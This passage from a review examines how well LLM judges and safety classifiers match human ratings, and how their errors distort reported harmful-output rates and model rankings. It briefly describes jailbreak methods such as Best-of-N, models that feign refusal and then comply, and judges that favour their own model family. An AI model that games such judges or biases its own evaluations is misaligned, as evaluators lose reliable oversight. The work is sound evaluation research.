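| Sensitivity | 90% | 63% |
| Specificity | 95% | 94.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Sensitivity falls this far because harm is rare. Of the 900 harmless outputs, 45 are now labeled "harmful", while 5 of the 100 harmful ones are labeled "harmless". In total, 140 outputs are therefore labeled "harmful", and almost a third of them are harmless. The rater correctly passes most of these, but each of those passes counts as a miss. Even a perfect rater would have an apparent sensitivity of only 68%.

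An evaluator who knows the share of wrong labels, e, can calculate the true agreement from the apparent agreement as (apparent agreement − e) / (1 − 2e). Here that gives (0.9005 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.945.

If the error rate is unknown, experts could recheck only the outputs on which the rater and the label disagree, about 100 in the example. If they correct every wrong label among these, agreement rises to 94.8%, very close to the rater's true accuracy. They would miss about three outputs on which the rater and the label are both wrong.

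Both remedies work only if the label errors are independent of the rater's errors. Rechecking the disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the annotators and the rater share. The lopsided split between experts and crowd in DICES is a reason to doubt that real label errors are random.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Errors in human labels limit how often an automated rater can agree with them. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect rater will agree with only 95% of them. Developers often treat the agreement between people as this limit, but two people usually agree less often than that because both make errors.

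If annotators are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two of them will agree on 82% of outputs, while a perfect rater would agree with either of them on 90%. A perfect rater would agree with the majority label from three such annotators about 97% of the time. A fourth annotator would match that label 88% of the time, and the rater from the worked example would match it 92% of the time because it is more accurate than the typical annotator.

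DICES shows how far apart these figures can be. The median annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the average of all 112. The average of three randomly chosen annotators reached 0.72, and when Movva and colleagues split the annotators into two random halves, the averages of the halves correlated at 0.95. A rater that reaches 0.51 has matched a typical individual and is still a long way from the limit. (GPT-4 got slightly beyond that point.)

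The supposed ceiling also fails when the labels are worse than the rater's answers. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) examined programs that link names in a text to the people or places they refer to. Annotators who reviewed finished answers sometimes preferred the program's answer to the original human label. This shows that some apparent errors were acceptable answers, but it doesn't prove that the programs were right, because the reviewers came from much the same pool of crowd workers as the original annotators.

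In the position paper *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue that education researchers rely too heavily on human agreement to decide whether labels are good. They want researchers to also check whether labels help to predict or improve learning. This is good advice where such an outcome exists, but most kinds of harm have no comparable outcome to check labels against.

### When poor labels make models look "super-human"

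Ratings of classroom teaching are a useful test case because even experts find teaching hard to rate. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) used ratings of maths lessons from about 50 US schools. The 63 raters watched videos and scored 13 aspects of teaching, such as how well the teacher explained things or dealt with pupils' errors. They had passed a certification exam and attended calibration meetings every two weeks, but the correlation between one rater's scores and another's was only 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the aspect.

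Hardy trained a family of language models on these ratings, using lesson transcripts. The models' scores correlated with those of a randomly chosen human rater at 0.33 to 0.57, higher than the human figure on all 13 aspects, which made the models "super-human" by this standard. This is probably partly because, as explained above, a model that learns from many raters can average out the quirks that each rater has individually.

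Hardy then tested whether the scores measured something stable about a teacher. If a score reflects teaching quality, it should vary mostly between teachers and less between lessons, lesson segments or raters. He measured this on a scale from 0 to 1. For the quality of explanations, human ratings scored 0.15, already poor, and the models' ratings scored 0.00. He concluded that the models had picked up speech patterns that go with higher scores but aren't specific to good explanations. For imprecise mathematical language, the models did better than people, 0.15 to 0.09.

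Another test checked whether low correlations came from noise or from a real lack of agreement. The standard correction for noise divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two sets of ratings' reliabilities. If both sets have a reliability of 0.11, even perfect underlying agreement would produce an observed correlation of only 0.11. After the correction, Hardy's trained models agreed with people on most aspects. GPT models from an earlier study had only been given instructions, and they still did not agree with people after the correction, so noise in the human labels can't explain their low scores. The correction can be too large when errors aren't random, and Hardy warns that a corrected value of 1.0 doesn't mean perfect agreement.

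All of the trained models also gave Black teachers lower scores than they should have on the aspect where human raters agreed least, and the models' correlations did not reveal this. Fewer than 1% of the training labels for that aspect had the top rating, and Hardy thinks the models overfitted to a small and possibly biased set of examples.

Still, he estimated that on some aspects, a school administrator who observed two lessons with help from several models would use 80% less human effort than two administrators who observed five lessons each, and the ratings would be as dependable. But he advises against using the models in schools in their current state, even with a person involved.

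## How far do automated raters depart from human ratings?

Some automated raters agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, while others give scores almost unrelated to human ratings. Much of the difference depends on the task, and some depends on how researchers measure agreement.

### Missed violations in a safety test

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, sent harmful requests to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in English and Hausa, a West African language. The requests covered topics such as local fraud schemes and home-made guns. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled all 1,440 responses safe or unsafe. Two safety experts also labelled a random sample of 270, and the judge matched their labels on 234 (86.7%).

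When the judge called a response unsafe, the experts agreed 94.4% of the time. This figure is the judge's precision, meaning the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. Said and Sani also give a false negative rate of 9.6% and conclude that the judge misses one violation in ten. But they divided the 26 missed violations by all 270 responses, including the safe ones. Their figures imply roughly the following counts:

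| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts say unsafe | 169 | 26 | 195 |
| Experts say safe | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 179 | 91 | 270 |

The judge missed 26 of 195 violations (13%) and flagged 10 of the 75 safe responses (also 13%), so its sensitivity and specificity are both about 0.87. The 13% false positive rate is much higher than the reported 3.7%.

The precision is high largely because the experts found 72% of the sampled responses unsafe. If only 100 of 1,000 outputs were unsafe, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 87 of those 100 and 120 of the 900 safe ones, so its precision would be 42%.

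By Cohen's kappa, the judge agreed with the expert labels as closely as the two experts agreed with each other, at about 0.69 in both cases. However, according to Said and Sani, its misses involved subtle harms that the experts caught. The judge's average confidence in its verdicts was 0.99, which left little room for low scores to identify the 13% it got wrong.

### Close agreement at a local council

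One of the more encouraging results comes from Westminster City Council in London. Knights, Conlan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance*, tested GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, as a judge of 118 trial conversations with a chatbot that answers questions from the council's website. The model and two people graded every conversation on seven criteria.

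On six criteria, including fluency, relevance and whether the chatbot's messages were risky or harmful, the judge's scores did not detectably differ from the people's. The data were between 3.8 and 14.1 times as probable if the scores were equal as if they differed, so the small sample is probably not the only reason for finding no difference. The exception was conciseness, where the judge's odds of giving a higher rating were about a sixth of the people's.

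But these tests compare the overall level of the scores, not whether the judge and the people gave the same verdict on the same conversation. If people flag two conversations and the judge flags two different ones, the totals still match. Harm was also rare. The judge later graded all 865 conversations and found no harmful messages in 98.6% of them. At that rate, a sample of 118 contains about two harmful conversations, which is too few to show whether the judge can catch harm.

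A second case from the council shows how a high agreement figure can mislead. Eight LLMs looked for 23 themes in 721 survey responses, and Knights and colleagues compared the results with one analyst's coding. GPT-4o-mini, the model they considered the best compromise, was right on 86.5% of the decisions. Most themes were absent from most responses, though, and for themes that were present its F1 score was only 0.38. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, where 1 is perfect.)

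Llama 3.1 8B found 82.5% of the themes that the analyst had marked, but the analyst had marked only 21.4% of the themes it reported. The better models often agreed with each other on themes that the analyst hadn't marked. The analyst had 16,583 decisions to make and may have missed some themes, or the models may all apply the themes too broadly.

### Random error, leniency and compressed scores

An average gap between a rater and people can hide several different problems. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, a study from Amazon Web Services, separate them with an equation. Slightly simplified, it is:

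judge's score = a + b × human score + s + f + random error

Here a is the judge's general leniency or severity, and b is how strongly its scores respond to differences that people see. The bonus s applies only to the judge's own outputs, and f only to outputs from other models in its family. For a perfect judge, b would be 1 and everything else 0.

If only the offset a is wrong, every score is too high or too low by the same amount, but the outputs are still ranked correctly. If the slope b is close to 0, the scores are compressed, so the judge gives similar scores to outputs that people rate very differently. Random error, by contrast, mostly averages out.

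In Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small judges scored answers too leniently and ranked them poorly. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B used a scale from 0 to 100 to score 300 answers from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019. Nine annotators scored the same answers. On average, Llama's scores were too high by 23 points and Qwen's by 9.5. Their correlations with the average human score were 0.28 and 0.34.

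Subtracting 23 points from all of Llama's scores would fix the average, but the correlation would stay at 0.28. Noise in the human labels can't explain the low correlation, because the annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other. The judges didn't score at random either. Each judge scored every answer three times, and Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. Averaging repeated runs would hardly have helped, because Llama made much the same mistakes on every run.

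The judges' correlations with human ratings varied a lot by type of question. Both judges did best on factual questions, where Llama reached 0.59 and Qwen 0.68. On mathematics, Qwen reached 0.51 and Llama only 0.03. These are small models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) studied LLMs' health advice in India. Fifteen data workers wrote health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam and rated the answers of three LLMs. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, a model from an Indian company, also rated the answers and gave nearly all of them close to the top score. The human ratings varied about four times as much, relative to the average.

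The correlation between the judges' and human ratings was about 0.13, so human ratings accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the judges' scores. Some of the wider spread in the human ratings may be noise, which would also lower the correlation. Even so, the judges' average scores ranked the three LLMs in broadly the same order as the human ratings did, with Llama 3.1 last.

When judges chose between two answers, which avoids the problem of a crowded scale, people preferred Qwen3's answers overall, while GPT-4o's choices favoured Sarvam-M's. An evaluator relying on GPT-4o would have recommended Sarvam-M to people who preferred Qwen3.

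In both studies, the LLM judges agreed more with each other than with people. The correlation between judges was 0.40 in the Indian study and 0.53 in Tiwari's. A jury of several LLMs would keep the errors its members share.

### Preference for a model's own family

An LLM judge that gives its own answers the highest scores may be biased, or its answers may really be the best. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings to tell these apart. Nine LLMs answered 596 prompts and then judged all 5,364 answers, and three trained annotators rated each answer. Their equation estimates how much higher a judge scores its own answers than other answers that people rated equally highly.

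As judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The favoured answers gained only around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.9 and 1. But if Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only 0.02 apart, the choice of judge could decide which ranked higher.

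Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge rates a certain style more highly than people do, and its own answers happen to have that style, the equation counts this as favouritism. They also left out potentially harmful prompts, so the results may not carry over to safety ratings.

Said and Sani looked for the same bias in their safety test by having GPT-4o relabel 150 responses. The Gemini judge and GPT-4o each rated 40% of Claude's responses safe, but the Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe and GPT-4o rated 18%. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because the difference is only four responses if the 150 were split evenly among the three chatbots, and comparing two LLMs can't show which was right.

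### Style, language and type of harm

Rewording or translating an output can change a judge's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) measured this with six judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. GPT-4o-mini responded to 300 requests for advice or automated decisions, many in regulated fields such as finance, and to 56 requests about violence, crime and similar topics. The judges assessed each response on six criteria, including safety, helpfulness and the presence of warnings.

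The study used no human labels, so it measures the judges' consistency rather than their accuracy. But if a judge rates a response safe and a faithful translation of it unsafe, at least one verdict must be wrong. The table shows how often each judge's safety verdicts matched across English and five other languages, along with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Judge | Advice: match | Advice: alpha | Violence: match | Violence: alpha |
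| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 93.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 94.7% | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | 97.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | 95.5% | 0.75 |
| Command A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 94.6% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | – | 84.6% | 0.50 |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are unreliable on advice in regulated fields and better at recognising overt harm such as violence. The alphas support this, but for four of the six judges, raw agreement with human ratings was higher on advice. This is the kappa paradox again, because those four judges gave nearly all the advice the same label. The test had too little variety to establish reliability, so low alphas of this kind don't show that the judges were wrong.

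The violence results may also flatter the judges. GPT-4o-mini refused most of those requests, and a refusal is easy to recognise in any language.

Disagreement between judges is better evidence that advice is a problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by rating most of the advice responses unsafe, reasoning that an LLM shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. This looks more like a disagreement about policy than a failure to notice something in the text. An evaluator could probably remove much of the disagreement by stating in the judge's instructions whether financial advice is allowed.

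Verdicts also changed when GPT-4o-mini rewrote the advice responses, for example in a more formal tone or with the conclusion first. But some rewrites made an endorsement stronger or weaker, which might change a careful human's verdict too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also cite earlier work in which apologetic or wordy phrasing affected judges' safety verdicts.

When LLM judges prefer a certain style, human raters may share that preference. In the Amazon study, LLM judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the effect almost disappeared once Spiliopoulou and colleagues accounted for the human ratings.

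### Raters and people on the DICES conversations

Movva and colleagues had five LLMs rate the 350 DICES conversations. GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average rating of the 112 annotators. That was higher than the correlation for about 81% of individual annotators, but well below the correlation for the average of three annotators' ratings.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Asking GPT-4 to analyse the conversation before rating it raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.47 to 0.59, but the same change lowered Llama 3.1 405B's from 0.58 to 0.53. A result from one prompt therefore doesn't show how well a model can judge conversations.

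GPT-4 disagreed with the majority of annotators on 48 conversations, mostly because it was more lenient about advice and stricter about prejudice. It passed 27 conversations that most annotators found unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. It flagged 21 that most annotators found safe, and in 15 of those the chatbot had made a biased statement, such as a positive stereotype, or had responded neutrally to a hateful remark. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the total number of flags, so comparing only the overall rates would hide them.

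Annotator error may explain some of these gaps. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that some annotators rated the whole conversation when they were supposed to rate only the chatbot's last reply. If a user says something hateful and the chatbot replies politely, these annotators may mark the item unsafe. A judge that follows the instructions and marks it safe then appears to have missed an unsafe item.

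It's less clear whether LLMs match some groups of people better than others. Movva and colleagues compared GPT-4 with each of the ten race and gender groups and found no significant differences, but the groups were too small to rule them out. For Latinx women, any correlation between 0.44 and 0.64 would have been compatible with chance. People within a group also varied a lot in how well they matched GPT-4, often as much as the annotators as a whole. When GPT-4 predicted which of two racial groups would find a conversation more unsafe, it did no better than chance.

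*AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a newer test of whether an LLM can stand in for human annotators. Four LLMs passed on DICES when the test drew its human panels from all annotators. Only one passed in all 13 groups the study defined by age, education, gender or race. The other three failed with Latinx annotators, and one of them also failed with two other groups. All of these failures were narrow, and some groups had as few as seven members, so the failures are little more than a reason to collect more data. The test also isn't hard to pass on DICES, because the annotators agreed so little among themselves.

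Larger gaps appeared on AI-generated images. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters based on Google's Gemma model judged the safety of images that people from many demographic groups had also rated. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order pairs of items and is 0 when the orders are unrelated. Tau was 0.024 by default and 0.23 when the prompt asked the model to represent a particular group's viewpoint, though the improvement was inconsistent. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.23 means that the model and the people put about 62% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing.

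### Where people disagree

Automated raters might do worst on outputs that people disagree about. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with open-ended requests that have many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the averages with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges.

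The correlations dropped substantially on answers that people disagreed about, and they also dropped on answers that people rated about equally highly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because developers mostly train models on examples where one answer is clearly better and people agree. A reward model may then give very different scores to two answers that people like equally.

Part of the drop would occur even if the raters were just as accurate on these answers. A correlation depends on how much the items differ, and it falls when researchers keep only similar ones. If the correlation is r in the full set and the spread of human scores shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, the new correlation is

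r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

as long as the rater responds to quality in the same way and makes errors of the same size. With r = 0.5 and u = 0.5, this gives 0.28. Answers that divide people probably have a narrower spread of averages too, since high and low ratings pull the average towards the middle. So the result shows that raters are poor at separating answers of similar quality, but the size of the drop overstates how much worse they get. For safety evaluations, this suggests reporting agreement separately for clear and contested cases.

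### Do newer raters do better?

Most of the automated raters in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. Some evidence suggests that better models make better judges. In the Amazon study, the stronger models' scores generally correlated more strongly with human ratings. In Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people worked with chatbots to produce images, job-application messages and funny acronyms, and GPT-5 scored the results. People also scored a subset, and GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs about as strongly as their scores correlated with each other.

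But newer models are not always better judges. Morabito and colleagues also used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released after GPT-5, to sort users' messages into "collaborative" and "directive". It reached only fair agreement with people, who reached moderate agreement with each other. On DICES, the newer GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4. In the Amazon study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no such bias. A developer who upgrades a judge should therefore repeat the comparison with people.

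### Why a rater can fail on new outputs

An automated rater's measured accuracy is an average over the outputs in its calibration sample. If a later set contains different outputs, the rater's accuracy on that set can differ even though the rater hasn't changed.

The simplest cause is a different mix of harms. Suppose a rater catches 98% of violent threats but only 60% of dangerous advice. If threats make up 80% of the harmful outputs in the calibration sample, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 90%. The next model has learned to refuse violent requests, and now threats make up only 30% of its harmful outputs. The rater's sensitivity falls to 71%. (Sensitivity stays fixed when harm as a whole becomes more or less common, but not when hard cases replace easy ones.)

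New models also write differently. A classifier that has learned that one chatbot's harmful answers usually open with "Sure, here's how" may miss the same content from a chatbot that starts with a warning. Said and Sani found many unsafe responses in which the chatbot first seemed to refuse and then provided the information.

Attacks on a model can distort its outputs further. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines judges as the attack, model and dataset change, and concludes that they can't reliably measure how well models resist attacks. It cites earlier tests which found that safety classifiers tend to be overconfident, and that their confidence is even less accurate on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and on responses from other models.

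This makes it hard to compare attacks. A new jailbreak may get a higher success rate than an old one because it produces more harmful answers, or because it produces more answers that the judge wrongly flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also describes research on models that respond to harmful requests with deceptive answers that only sound harmful. A classifier that reacts to tone counts these as successful attacks. Human labels on answers from the old attack aren't enough to tell whether the new one produces more harmful answers, because the judge may make different errors on the new one.

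The problem gets worse when a developer uses the rater to choose or train the system that it will later evaluate. For example, a chatbot might write 100 answers to a prompt, and the developer might keep the one with the highest score. In a simple model, each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, and the errors average zero. On ordinary answers, this rater looks good because it has no overall bias and its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality.

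However, the winning answer probably ranks first partly because the rater's error favoured it. On average, half of its lead over a typical answer comes from that error and half from higher quality, so the real improvement is half what the rater's scores show. Training a model against the rater searches through far more than 100 answers and can find kinds of answer that were never in the calibration sample, on which the rater's errors may be much larger.

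For these reasons, high agreement between an automated rater and people on last year's model is weak evidence that they will agree on this year's. A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. When it gives a harmful-output rate from an automated rater, the most useful supporting evidence is a comparison of the rater's ratings with human ratings of that model's own outputs. The comparison should cover the attacks used in the evaluation and report sensitivity and specificity for each type of harm, the number of annotators, and how often the annotators agreed with each other.

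## What does a rater's error do to the reported score?

An evaluator usually reports the share of a model's outputs that the rater flags and treats it as the harmful-output rate. Missed harm makes this share too low, and false alarms make it too high. The size of the score's error depends on both the rater and how common harm is.

### From the true rate to the flagged rate

Some of the flagged outputs are harmful ones that the rater catches. Their share of all outputs is the true harmful-output rate times the sensitivity. The rest are harmless outputs that the rater flags by mistake, and their share is the harmless fraction times (1 − specificity). Adding the two gives:

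flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The rater in the worked example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If 10% of a model's outputs are harmful, the flagged rate is

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135

so the evaluator reports 13.5%.

The same rater can also understate harm. It misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, so its errors cancel out when there are two harmless outputs for every harmful one, a true rate of 33%. Above that rate, the reported score is too low. For example, a model with a true rate of 60% would score 56%.

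### Equal errors shrink the gap between models

Suppose a second model has a true rate of 5%. The same rater flags 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.25% of its outputs. The models are really 5 points apart, but the reported gap is only 4.25 points. Rearranging the formula shows why:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first term is 5% for both models, so it cancels when you subtract one score from the other. The reported gap is therefore the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 here. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J.

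Relative comparisons are distorted more, because the 5% stays in both scores. The second model produces half as much harm as the first, but its reported rate is only 31% lower.

Real raters can have much smaller factors. Said and Sani's safety judge, with sensitivity and specificity both about 0.87, has a factor of about 0.73. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Choi, Kuai and colleagues had LLMs check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions with images. GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the correct answers but also 40% of the wrong ones, for a factor of 0.44, so a true 10-point gap in accuracy would be reported as 4.4 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a judge calls every response correct and so gives every model a score of 100%.

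Apart from sampling error, the better model still gets the better score as long as the rater has the same sensitivity and the same specificity for both models and the factor is above zero.

### Unequal errors can reverse a ranking

Now suppose the rater's specificity falls to 0.88 on the second model's outputs, perhaps because that model writes in a style the rater mistakes for harm. Its flagged rate becomes

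0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.159

The second model now scores 15.9% and the first 13.5%, so the model that produces half as much harm looks worse.

The ranking would flip if specificity on the second model's outputs fell below 0.905. Sensitivity on the first model's outputs would have to fall much further, from 0.90 to below 0.475, to flip it. Specificity has the larger effect because it applies to the 95% of the second model's outputs that are harmless, while sensitivity applies only to the 10% of the first model's outputs that are harmful.

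For ranking models, unequal error matters more than average error, so a worse rater can get the order right if it is equally bad on both models. A rater with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80 on both would report rates of 25% and 22.5%. Both are far too high, but the first model is still correctly ranked as more harmful. This rater labels only about 79% of outputs correctly, while the rater that reversed the order is right on 94.5% of the first model's outputs and 88% of the second's.

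Small differences in sensitivity, the share of good replies that a judge marks as good, also matter when good replies are common. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, considers an LLM judge that rates a support chatbot's replies. A new version of the chatbot raises the true share of good replies by 2 points, to 65%. If the judge's sensitivity is 90% for the old version but 87% for the new one, with a specificity of 95% for both, the reported change is −0.25 points, and the company might drop a real improvement. With sensitivity unchanged at 90%, the judge's errors would only have shrunk the reported gain to 1.7 points. The drop to 87% means the judge misses another 3% of the new version's good replies, which lowers the reported share by 1.95 points.

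Fiedler (2026) measured a reversal of this kind in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
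| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Correct answers the judge accepted | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Wrong answers the judge rejected | 34.8% | 39.5% |

(The last two rows come from a separate set of questions, so the formula reproduces the judge's scores only roughly.)

Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the judge scored it 12.7 points lower, mainly because the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked Gemma 3 lower, so a judge favouring its own model family can't explain the result. Part of the explanation may be that the judges had a stricter standard. They were told to accept only accurate and sufficient reasoning, so a judge that followed its instructions and rejected a right answer reached by poor reasoning would be counted as wrong.

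On law questions, Mistral Large overrated both models by similar amounts, so the gap between their scores was 2.5 points, almost the same as the true gap of 2.6. An accurate gap therefore doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate.

### Why rare harms are hardest to measure

False alarms make up a larger share of the score as harm becomes rarer. The table uses the original rater, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

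| True harmful-output rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 51% |
| 1% | 5.85% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 5.09% | 98% |

If 0.1% of outputs are harmful, 100,000 outputs include 100 harmful ones. The rater flags 90 of these and 4,995 harmless outputs, giving a score of about 5.1%. A model that produced nothing harmful would still score 5%. Halving the true rate to 0.05% would lower the score by only 0.04 percentage points, while a drop in the rater's specificity from 0.95 to 0.94 would raise it by about one point. At such a low rate of harm, the score mostly reflects the rater's errors. The rater would need a specificity of about 0.999 for even half of its flags to be correct.

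In the trial at Westminster City Council, the judge found no harmful messages in 98.6% of the chatbot's conversations. A judge that wrongly flags 1.4% of harmless conversations (a specificity of 98.6%) would be expected to give the same figure for a chatbot that was never harmful, so the remaining 1.4% may contain some real harm or none.

Jailbreak tests that make many attempts can have the same problem. An attack called Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of one harmful request, and evaluators usually count a success if the rater flags any of the responses. Suppose none of the responses is harmful, but the rater wrongly flags one in 10,000 on average. If its errors are independent, 63% of requests would still count as successes after 10,000 attempts. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, nearly all would.

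*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives some evidence that this happens in practice. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to an automated judge. When the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that people confirmed as harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest. People labelled only outputs that the judge had flagged, so this adjustment corrects for false alarms but not for harmful outputs the judge missed.

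### Why rating more outputs doesn't help

Automated raters are cheap to run, so an evaluator can easily rate more outputs. This reduces sampling error, the error due to which outputs happen to be in the test. The rater's own errors remain, because it makes them at the same rate in a large test as in a small one.

Suppose the rater flags 27 of 200 outputs, or 13.5%. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 8.8% to 18.2%, which includes the true rate of 10%. With the same flagged share, the interval is 11.4% to 15.6% for 1,000 outputs and 13.3% to 13.7% for 100,000, and both exclude the true rate. These narrower intervals accurately estimate how often the rater would flag this model's outputs, but readers will probably take them as estimates of how often the outputs are harmful.

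More data can also make an evaluator confident in the wrong winner. In the reversed example, the models scored 13.5% and 15.9%. With 1,000 outputs from each, the margin of error on the 2.4-point gap is about 3.1 points, so a careful evaluator wouldn't name a winner. With 10,000 from each, the margin is 1 point, so the evaluator would name the wrong model.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about comparisons of jailbreak success rates. They imagine a clinical study that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. The difference might be statistically significant, but nobody would accept it as evidence that the new treatment was better.

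### Published scores that changed with the rater

Replacing the rater has changed the rankings on a prominent benchmark. HELM, a public comparison of language models from Stanford, measured toxicity with Perspective API, an online classifier that its operator retrains from time to time, often without telling users. HELM scored each model once, so older models on its leaderboard had scores from older versions of the classifier, which were in effect different raters.

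In April 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues ran the stored outputs through the then-current version (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of the 37 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd (first place is the least toxic). Such a small change could move it 12 places because many models had similar scores.

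The classifier had changed even more over a longer period. In RealToxicityPrompts, the source of HELM's prompts, the number of prompts classed as toxic fell from 21,744 in the published data to 11,676 in February 2023. Pozzobon and colleagues didn't compare either version with new human labels, so their results show that the rankings depended on the version, but not which version was more accurate.

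Changing only a judge's instructions can also have a large effect on the score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same responses under 12 sets of instructions, which shared one definition of harm but differed in wording and procedure. DeepSeek V3's harmful-output rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the six models tested, had a lower rate than GLM-5 under one set of instructions (5.8% against 7.9%) and a higher rate under another (16.8% against 15.0%).

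Most of this variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. Across the 12 sets of instructions, the harmful-output rate on these requests varied by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological harms and none for harassment. The judge seems to have been much less consistent about what counts as copying than about more obvious dangers. Zhang had no human labels either, so none of the 12 results can be treated as the correct one.

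The largest differences appear when evaluators swap the whole scoring method. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested every combination of five safety benchmarks' prompts and scoring methods on 13 open models. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer rated 97% of responses unsafe, while the other four scorers rated between 12% and 45% of the same responses unsafe. Much of this gap comes from different definitions, since the ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the strictest of the others requires specific harmful details. But a scorer that flags 97% of responses also leaves little room for models' scores to differ.

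Even without that scorer, one finance model's rank varied by nine places across the combinations of prompts and scorers. The ranks of the models near the top and bottom varied much less. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe.

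## Can a small human sample correct the score?

A small human sample can correct the score under some assumptions. If people label a random sample of the outputs, the evaluator can estimate the automated rater's errors and remove their average effect from the score. This makes a biased rater usable, but it reduces the need for human labels less than one might hope, especially when harm is rare.

### Working backwards from the flagged rate

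The oldest correction comes from disease screening, where a test also misses some cases and raises false alarms. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a way to recover the true rate, and Choi and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. It takes the formula for the flagged rate and solves it for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

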